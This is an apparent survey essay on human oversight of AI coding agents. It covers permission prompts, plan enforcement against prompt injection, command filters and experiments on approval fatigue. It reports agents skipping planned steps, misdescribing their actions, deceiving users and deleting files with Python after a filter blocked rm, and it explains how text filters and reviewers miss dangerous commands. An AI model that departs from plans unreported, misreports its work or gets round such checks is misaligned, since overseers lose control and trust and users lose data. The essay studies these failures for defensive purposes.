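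The models departed from the plan in different ways. When a bug was easy, GPT-5 mini often skipped the test meant to reproduce it. Two DeepSeek models often began that test before looking at the code. Devstral-small usually followed the order but added phases of its own. When the researchers told it to fix the bug before writing the test, it still tended to write the test first. Liu and colleagues think that habits from training conflict with the plan, and that the plan loses influence as a run gets longer. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs.

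These models were small or older, and no user had approved the plan, so the results don't measure how often current agents depart from approved plans. Some departures were useful. Agents fixed a few bugs only when they had no plan. When they had one, the reproduction test it called for came out wrong and led them to try repeated fixes that failed. A user might be glad that the agent skipped a step but would still need to know about it.

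*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a similar case outside coding, in which a search agent gave its final answer without completing the investigation in its plan.

In early user sessions for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agent error researchers saw most often was a mismatch between the action an agent described and the one it carried out. Users could check the record of finished work for such mismatches, but participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small errors with large consequences in records of this kind.

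An agent can also report its own departures from a plan. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes an agent that checks a plan for ambiguities before running it and asks the user about any unresolved choice that matters. If a tool fails or the agent makes a material change, it has to review its adjustments before it reports back. This helps only when the agent recognises that it has changed something important.

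### Holding the agent to the plan

When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose a permission mode, which determines which later calls need approval. Other designs enforce the plan itself.

Designs that hold an agent to a fixed plan are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In the design that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses, a planner decides which tool calls the task requires before the agent reads any outside content. A monitor then checks every call against the plan. If an email tells the agent to forward the user's inbox, the agent may try to obey, but the monitor blocks the call because forwarding isn't in the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, also recommends keeping the plan unchanged during execution.

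*SPA* (2026) explains that CaMeL, a system of this kind, divides the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a program and never receives what the tools return. The other reads the emails and web pages but can't change the program. Rules also govern each tool call. ACE, a related system, also withholds the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, since a malicious tool could hide instructions there. The planner describes the kinds of tool it needs, and a later stage matches them to installed tools.

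Outside content can still affect the calls that the plan allows. If the plan is to read a plumber's invoice and pay it, the invoice determines how much the agent pays. Enforcing a plan also doesn't correct faults already in it. If the plan includes running `cleanup.sh`, the script would still delete the developer's test data.

CaMeL enforces a plan written as a program, but most people asked to approve it would want to read a description in ordinary language. They would need some assurance that the description matches the program. Otherwise, they could approve one plan while the system enforced another.

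Settling the plan early also makes the agent less flexible. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the researchers had to add the output format to every tool's description before the agents performed reasonably well, which they consider a modest, one-time job. Unexpected events are harder to prepare for. In the expenses example, the plan would need a branch for a rejected receipt, or the agent would have to stop and ask the user to approve a new plan.

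The currency task shows what can happen without either option. The assistant in He and colleagues' experiment couldn't add a step once execution had begun, so participants who noticed during execution that it hadn't sold the dollars couldn't insert the missing transaction. None of the participants who checked every call but couldn't edit the plan completed the task.

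## Can people tell what a command or a piece of code will do?

An agent can write a good plan and then fill in the wrong date, amount or folder. These errors first appear in the tool call. The call is what the harness will run, so a person who reads it doesn't have to trust the agent to do what the request or plan described.

Reviewing a command before it runs sometimes works very well. In one of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, to move a file. Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt kept the command from running. The request was fine, and a plan to "move the file" would have looked fine too.

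The prompt has to show the whole call, but it doesn't always do so. In another report, Codex's prompt showed only the part before `&&`, which joins one command to the next, so users couldn't see the commands that followed. Even a prompt that shows the whole call can leave out important information.

### When a harmful call looks like a harmless one

In the disk-space example, the agent issues the call `bash scripts/cleanup.sh`. Suppose it issues this call in two projects, with identical approval prompts. In one project, the script deletes only old builds. In the other, a build folder links to the test data, and the script deletes that too.

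Let *r* be the probability that a reviewer refuses when they see this prompt. If they know nothing else that distinguishes the two projects, *r* must be the same in both. Over many such calls, they will refuse the same share of harmful calls as harmless ones, so their catch rate will equal their false refusal rate, as it would if they tossed a coin. Reading the prompt more carefully may change *r*, but it will change it equally for both kinds of call.

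This assumes that the reviewer has no information beyond the prompt. A developer who opens the script or remembers creating the link knows more and may do better.

The argument also applies only to calls that look the same, and an agent's calls are usually a mixture. Suppose that 40% of the harmful calls contain a visible mistake that never occurs in a legitimate call, while the other 60% run scripts whose contents the prompt doesn't show. Suppose also that 30% of the legitimate calls run scripts and look just like the harmful ones. A reviewer who spots every visible mistake and refuses a share *r* of the script calls will have these rates:

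catch rate = 0.4 + 0.6 × *r*

false refusal rate = 0.3 × *r*

If people approve every script, they catch 40% of the harmful calls and refuse no legitimate ones. If they refuse half the scripts, they catch 70% of the harmful calls and refuse 15% of the legitimate ones. If they refuse every script, they catch all the harmful calls and refuse 30% of the legitimate ones. However skilled they are, they can't catch more than 40% of the harmful calls without refusing some legitimate ones.

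It may still be sensible for someone with irreplaceable data to refuse every script. But that decision is the same for every script, so a standing rule could apply it without anyone having to review each one.

### What a reviewer needs to know

A reader can tell what some commands will do from the text alone, but only if they know the language. An example is the command run by the agent that deleted a home directory while trying to delete a file named `~`. In a command such as `rm -rf ~`, `rm` deletes, `-r` includes folders and everything inside them, and `-f` turns off any requests for confirmation. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces `~` with the home directory's location, such as `/home/maria`, so `rm` deletes that directory instead of the file. Writing `./~` would have referred to the item called `~` in the current folder. A reviewer who knows about the replacement would refuse the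 command at once, but one who doesn't would think it deletes the file, as the agent intended.

Square brackets cause similar trouble in PowerShell, a command language used mostly on Windows. Web developers often give folders names like `[id]`. PowerShell reads the brackets as "any one of these characters", so `Remove-Item [id]` deletes items named `i` or `d`, even though it looks like it would delete the `[id]` folder. In one report, an agent in Cursor, another coding product, failed to escape brackets in its delete commands and wiped an entire drive instead of a folder inside a project.

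The effect of other commands depends on something that isn't in their text. For example, `rm -rf *` deletes nearly everything in the current folder. Claude Code once ran it to empty a build folder, but the user had interrupted the agent earlier, and its shell was in the project's top-level folder instead. A reviewer who understood the command would still have needed to know which folder the shell was in.

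In another case, Claude Cowork copied files and then deleted the originals. These were empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 legal documents. Copying files before deleting the originals looks careful, and the harm is hard to see in either command alone.

Even a trivial edit can produce a command that is tedious to read. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The resulting prompt contained a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for the old and new words. Only `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` changed anything. The reviewer has to find that part, know that `-i` overwrites the file, and notice that `../` refers to the folder above the current one. In the researchers' tests on routine tasks, Codex's longest command was 330 characters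 long.

### What the 290 reports can and can't establish

Zhong and colleagues gathered their reports from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Besides the 158 incidents of confirmed harm, the collection has 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that weren't shown to have caused harm.

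The researchers then assigned causes, often several to one report. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's part in approval in 105. Most of the model's errors were the wrong goals, wrong scopes and misused tools described earlier. The reports suggest that some of these errors are easier to see in a call than others, although the researchers didn't measure this.

A wrong goal is often visible in the type of command an agent uses. One agent deleted a user's teaching resources when it should have archived the files it couldn't categorise, and another deleted a directory instead of renaming it. People who can recognise a delete command could notice either mistake. They can notice a wrong scope only if the command makes clear what it will affect. One agent was supposed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. To catch that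 from a list of file names, the user would have to remember which files the agent had created. Misused tools are the hardest mistakes for a lay reader to spot, because the error may be a single missing quotation mark. A delete command with broken quoting wiped more than 350 gigabytes from a drive, even though the user had switched on Cursor's protections against deleting files and touching files outside the project.

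In 80 of the 105 reports involving the user, actions had run with automatic approval, so nobody had reviewed them. Thirty-one reports, including some of those 80, involved what Zhong and colleagues call uninformative approval, where the prompt showed a command but not its effects on files. These 31 reports show that prompts can be uninformative, but not how often that misleads someone. Not all of them describe a person approving a harmful command they couldn't understand. One is the complaint about Codex hiding everything after `&&`, and another is a demonstrated attack that used `python3 setup.py`.

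The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm per session, because the number of harmful sessions and the total number of sessions are both unknown. If the 158 incidents were all the harm in 10 million sessions, the rate would be about one in 63,000. With a billion sessions, it would be one in 6.3 million. If users had publicly reported only one incident in a hundred, both rates would be a hundred times higher. Some harm also goes unnoticed. In the reports that recorded whether the user knew about the harm, 10% of users found out late and 8% remained unaware, typically because an attacker had silently copied passwords or keys.

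Comparisons between products have the same problem. The collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but the difference could simply reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. Nor can the reports be used to estimate how often people catch bad commands, since few people post publicly about one they refused, though the Copilot user who had asked to move a file did.

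### Why filters on command text fail

Software that reads only the text of a command, such as the filters that harnesses apply, faces the same limit as a person who reads only the text.

As in the disk-space example, a filter on `rm` misses other commands that delete the same files. In one report, Codex's built-in filter blocked `rm`, and the agent deleted the files with Python instead. Agents normally try another method when a command fails, so the agent may not have been trying to evade the filter.

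The same program can also do different things depending on its options. `find` normally searches for files, but adding `-delete` makes it delete whatever it finds. A rule that allows every command beginning with `find` would therefore allow deletions. Security researchers have used similar options to make approved commands run any code they chose.

Filters can also stop harmless work. One Claude Code user had allowed `find` commands, but the filter didn't recognise them when the agent passed their output to another program, so the user kept getting prompts.

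A related weakness appears in 77 reports. Harnesses have their own tools for reading and editing files, but the rules for these tools often don't cover shell commands. If a rule stops the agent from opening a file with the harness's reading tool, the agent may still be able to display it with `cat`, a standard shell command. Zhong and colleagues conclude that rules should apply to files rather than commands, and they built a filesystem that works this way.

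### How practitioners judge permission requests

People have some advantages over a filter, because they know what they asked for and may know which files matter. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how software practitioners use this knowledge. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

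Of those 107 people, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Others said they skim them (33.6%), check which file the request names (31.8%), focus on the command or title (25.2%), or approve by default (20.6%). People could choose more than one answer.

They look more closely when a request seems risky or out of place. Most (76.6%) are more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% are more careful with requests they didn't expect. If a request doesn't fit the task, 67.3% are less likely to grant it. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. He asks agents to explain deletions and prefers to do the justified ones himself.

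These are sensible habits, and they would catch a command like Copilot's, which would have deleted a folder instead of moving a file. They work less well when the risk isn't visible in the text of the call. For example, `bash scripts/cleanup.sh` contains no delete command, names a project file and fits the task of freeing up disk space, so someone who looks harder at deletions and unexpected requests would have no reason to examine it closely.

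Nearly everyone in the survey (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Reading can't destroy a file, but it can disclose a secret, and leaks made up 17% of the incidents and attacks in Zhong and colleagues' collection. In one leak, an agent used `cat` to display the settings file `.npmrc`, which contained a login token. In the survey, 61.7% of people said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, but they could apply that rule to this command only if they knew what programmers keep in `.npmrc`.

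Much of what agents do is invisible to the people supervising them. Interviewees were often unsure how an agent decides when to ask for permission, what happens to their data, and what "sub-agents" (helpers that some agents start in the background) are doing. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Another said he trusted his tool, but that this didn't mean it did what it claimed. In the survey, 62.6% had similar doubts, and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what an agent had accessed.

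Even so, 73% of the 115 survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. The two groups answered different kinds of question, so their answers aren't directly comparable. But an interview gives people time to discover what they can't explain, and Salerno and colleagues warn that people usually overrate their own understanding. The participants were also volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online forums. Nobody tested whether they could tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

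### Finding security flaws in longer code

Sometimes an agent writes a whole program and asks for permission to run or save it. If the code is complete, the reviewer can in principle see everything it will do. Research on code review, in which programmers check one another's changes, gives some idea of how much reviewers notice.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. Most were professional software engineers, and 65% reviewed code daily. The researchers had planted two security flaws. If a database error occurred, the program would write the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

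One group received no instructions about security. The researchers told the other three to look for security problems and gave two of those groups a checklist.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
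| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Telling people what kind of problem to look for made a large difference, but the checklists added no significant improvement, even when they pointed to the flaws in this particular code. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share who found the MD5 flaw rose from 21% without instructions to 62% across the three instructed groups, about three times as many. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports a similar effect from an earlier experiment. Participants finished a review, learned that the code contained a vulnerability and could then look again. A significant share of those who had missed it now found it.

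Every participant in the 2022 experiment saw flawed code, so it measured how often reviewers caught a flaw but not how often they would wrongly reject sound code. Reviewers had to identify the actual flaw, so the instructed groups probably didn't do better just by objecting to everything. They might still have raised more false alarms on sound code.

Answering an approval prompt that only asks whether to proceed is closer to the first group's task. It may be harder in practice, because these participants had set out to review code, while a prompt interrupts someone doing something else. But many tool calls are much shorter than 160 lines. Even with instructions, about half missed the logged password, although it was visible in the code.

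### Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than those written by people. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

People have reason to be suspicious of code written by AI agents. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that an automatic scanner flagged 853 possible weaknesses in 675 security-related changes written by agents, though scanners also raise false alarms.

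Experiments find smaller differences in what reviewers do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But their eyes made jumps of about the same length in labelled and unlabelled code, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were no more thorough.

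*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Telling them that the author was junior lowered their ratings of the same code's quality, readability and security, but telling them that the author had used AI did not. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually made at least one comment compulsory. Neither experiment measured how many faults people found.

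The closest evidence on approval comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written made no reliable difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. So reviewers may need help understanding complex code more than reminders that an AI wrote it. However, in a study of 28 students that Rahman and colleagues also describe, those who knew that an AI had written the code checked it more and did better at repairing it.

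People may check even less when they have asked for the code themselves. In a small exercise in *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 17 of 21 participants submitted AI-supplied code containing both flaws the researchers had planted.

### Which kind of expertise helps

There is only weak evidence for giving difficult approvals to the most senior person available. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, years of professional experience didn't significantly predict who found the flaws. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of developers writing code with and without Google's Gemini, found that even previous security experience had no significant effect on how secure the code was. That study tested writing code rather than reviewing it, and the lack of a significant effect in a modest sample doesn't prove that experience is useless.

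Knowledge of the particular flaw seems to matter more. During coding sessions in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), more senior participants missed a critical error in how a program checked users' permissions, but a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught it. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the uninstructed reviewers who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge or experience. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that emailed its staff warnings about this kind of mistake.

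## How well do people review when the prompts keep coming?

A developer supervising an agent may answer dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless commands, while trying to finish something else. Even someone who knows what `rm -rf ~` does may approve it under those conditions.

### Fatigue, automation bias and rarity

At least three things can lead people to approve a dangerous command they would otherwise have recognised. One is approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise prompts less as they answer more of them. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself, which can affect even the first prompt. The third is the rarity of dangerous commands. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it seldom appears, even if they aren't tired and no machine is advising them.

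These causes need different remedies. If a product dropped half of its prompts at random, users would tire less, but dangerous commands would be just as rare among the remaining prompts.

Much of the early evidence on fatigue comes from security warnings. In a 2013 study of 25.4 million browser warnings, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that people clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026) quotes that figure in an argument about agents. Fatigue may not explain it, since people in the same study clicked through only about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings. Later research found that repetition does reduce attention, an effect called habituation. Digital Applied cites a 2020 review in which the decline begins after two or three exposures. Salerno and colleagues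 note in their summary of this research that changing how a warning looks can also change how people respond.

Studies of app permissions found a different problem. Android phones used to show a list of permissions before the user installed an app. In 2012, Felt and colleagues reported that only 17% of people paid attention to the list during installation, and that few understood it. Android later began asking for permission when an app first needed something, such as the camera. Other studies found that people's answers depend on the context, which a list at installation can't convey.

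In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Both errors are examples of automation bias. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that experts show this bias too, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

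*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a recent trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, found strong deference to an AI agent. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent. For each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Since both options were reasonable, following the agent wasn't an error, and its arguments may have persuaded people. But there were only four decisions, so a long series of approval prompts can't explain the result.

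People also seldom notice when an agent deceives them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people with agents that misled them, and between 8.6% and 25% noticed, depending on the warning they saw.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner ran the founding experiment on rarity, in which people searched for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later work found that some of these misses were hasty answers that people would correct if given the chance. Much of the rest came from people becoming less willing to report a target as targets became rarer, so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms.

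That change can be partly reasonable. Suppose half of all dangerous commands contain a suspicious feature, such as an unfamiliar web address, and 1% of harmless commands contain it too. If one command in three is dangerous, about 96% of the commands with that feature are dangerous. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 5% are. A reviewer who has learned that dangerous commands are rare should therefore be less alarmed by the feature, but a 5% chance of losing a home directory is usually still enough reason to refuse the command.

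### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people would notice one dangerous command among ordinary prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured.

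Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the model reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the model reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction.

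| | Model reviewer blocked | Model reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Chance could explain only a small part of this gap. With so many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human catch rate runs from about 12% to 16%.

A person would also have added little as a second check. Together, the testers and the model stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the model alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the model blocked, but only six (5%) of the 116 it allowed. They would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the model's, so some commands seem to have been harder for both.

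### Which way the design could push the result

The testers weren't working in their own projects, which probably lowered their catch rate. They had no files of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers seem to reason this way, since 82.2% of those in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers also lacked a developer's knowledge of which files matter and what the agent should be doing.

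The testers might also have been more careful than ordinary users because they knew they were being evaluated and hadn't spent months answering prompts in the same project. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time.

The testers' skills also matter. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in its chart caption. If some couldn't read shell commands well, the experiment would underestimate how many dangerous commands an experienced developer would catch.

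Developers in their own projects would probably catch more than 13.6%. But they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the model on these commands, and nothing about the setting obviously makes that much difference.

Anthropic also makes the model reviewer, which did better. That commercial interest doesn't change what a tester clicks, and an outside vendor recorded the approvals, but it could have influenced the choice of commands, which Anthropic doesn't list. If most of them belonged to categories that the model reviewer has explicit rules against, its catch rate would overstate how well it does in real work. Commands that plainly break a rule should also be easy for a person to recognise, so this could have raised both rates. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%.

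Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the model refused harmless commands in this experiment, so the testers' skill is hard to judge. If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, they couldn't tell the two apart at all. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do, they had some ability to recognise danger but rarely used it.

The model probably did not reach 89% by blocking a large share of harmless commands too, which would have made the result much less impressive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work. But those were different calls and an earlier version of the reviewer, and there is no matching figure for people.

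### Why people caught fewer commands later in a session

According to Anthropic, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't much harder to catch. Approval fatigue may well explain some of the fall, but the early and late parts of a session can differ in other ways too.

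The testers who review late prompts may differ from those who review early ones. A tester who reads each prompt and questions the agent works more slowly and may see only 30 prompts in a session. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands throughout, while the other half are quick and catch 5% throughout. The average early in a session is 17%. If only the quick testers get past 50 prompts, the late average is 5%. In this example, the catch rate falls by the same amount as in the experiment, without anyone getting tired. The real testers surely didn't divide so neatly, but Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor decided where to place the dangerous command or whether careful testers saw fewer prompts.

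People also learn during a session. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, which could produce the rarity effect, and to think the agent is competent, which could increase automation bias. A break might relieve tiredness without changing the expectation that prompts will be harmless. Testers near the end of a paid session may also have been in a hurry.

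Experimenters could separate these causes by giving everyone the same number of prompts, varying how many contain a dangerous command, and placing those prompts at random. They could also give some people a break before a dangerous command appears.

A browser game offers weaker evidence that the same people get worse with time. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes the game, in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters grouped the games by how many commands the player completed, which avoids comparing quick players late in the game with everyone at the start. Players in every group improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end. However, they may have been rushing to finish a few more commands before time ran out.

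### What happens when dangerous commands are common

The game also shows how people review when they know they have to find threats. Across more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught about 66% of them on average. They missed only 11.7% of openly destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a computer.

| | Share of actions that were harmful or unauthorised | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
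|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, people approving every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Wauters, browser game | About 34% | 66% | Not given overall |
| Anthropic, paid testers | One prompt per session | 14% | Not given |

The pattern fits the rarity effect, but these studies don't isolate it. Wauters warned the players and kept score. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, some of which they may have wanted. Anthropic's testers also had a coding job to do.

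Still, the game suggests that ignorance of commands isn't the main reason for the testers' misses. If the two groups had similar knowledge, most testers could have recognised an openly destructive command had they been looking for one.

This vigilance also led players to refuse safe commands. They refused `rm -rf dist/`, which clears out generated files before a new build, 45% of the time, and a harmless change to the source of a project's packages 59% of the time. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while refusing at most one in five safe commands. A developer who reviewed real work this way would often stop the agent from doing what they had asked.

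Even players who expected threats often didn't read what was on the screen. The command they missed most was `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. A developer who approves a command like `bash scripts/cleanup.sh` usually can't see the script, but the game displayed it in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Part of the script sent data to an outside server, and players still approved the command 64.7% of the time. They missed the three attacks of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code.

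### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic compares prompts with plans, and also treats the 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign of careless review in itself. That argument is much weaker than it sounds because, as Anthropic accepts, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that prompt and so approve 99.9% of them. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 prompts in every 1,000, compared with the perfect reviewer's one.

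More generally, let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, counting every refusal of a command that isn't dangerous. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c* − (1 − *d*) × *f*

When *d* is 0.001, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate depends almost entirely on how often people refuse commands that aren't dangerous. The table shows four possible reviewers of the same 1,000 prompts.

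| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused (of 1) | Other prompts refused (of 999) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Catches the danger and also redirects the agent 29 times | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 0.03 on average | About 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A 97% approval rate could therefore result from either excellent or useless review. People may reasonably refuse even safe commands, for example when the agent has chosen a clumsy method or is working on the wrong file.

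In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of prompts. By August, the share they refused had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have got better at proposing what they wanted, or people who disliked the prompts may have moved to auto mode. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. In another post, it cites the 93% figure and then says that users pay less attention to each prompt as approvals add up. The approval rate isn't evidence for that claim, though the fall from 17% to 5% in the experiment gives it some support.

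### How users avoid the prompts

Users' settings are clearer evidence that many of them don't want to review every command. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a permission prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. For example, `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with `python`. A Python program can delete files, send them to a stranger or run other shell commands, so the rule permits much more than its wording suggests. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar languages, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule.

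Users can also switch the prompts off. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. These figures don't have the same problem as the approval rate, because a user who switches prompts off has chosen not to review the commands. That choice isn't always careless, since some developers make it inside a sandbox, and "don't ask again" may cover only a harmless test command. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without prompts ran in a sandbox.

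One obvious reason to avoid prompts is how many there are. Zhong and colleagues describe users who allow everything because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who complained about having to click something every ten seconds, which he thought defeated the purpose of working faster. Yet 22.4% of the people they surveyed refused to give blanket permission and preferred to answer each time.

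If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, even perfect reviewers would stop only 75% of those commands. At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, they would stop about 10%.

### Who approves without looking closely

People who still see prompts seem to often approve them without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven types of action. The share for a single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, so people seem to review somewhat more closely when the risk is obvious.

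Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers can still inspect the code after the agent has finished, but this may not reveal what a command did, because a command can delete or disclose something without leaving any trace in the code.

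Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

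These are self-reports, and each person decides what counts as "often" or "close". The sample wasn't representative, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Still, developers have little obvious reason to exaggerate how carelessly they approve commands.

The effort of supervising may be part of the explanation. Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy generally reported checking approvals less closely.

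### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of users who stop approving each action. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that users come to rely less on approving actions beforehand and more on stepping in when something goes wrong.

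The people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, since those who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have given up earlier. But the rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Much more often, they let it finish and then objected, pushing back after roughly 46% of their prompts, including when they relied on it to write all the code.

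People mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than refusing dangerous commands. Anthropic used Claude to classify these reasons and found that the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Users may also have too little time to step in. Someone watching the agent can interrupt a long task that has gone wrong, and someone who objects afterwards can get the agent to rewrite bad code. But half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, and a delete command can finish before the user has read it.

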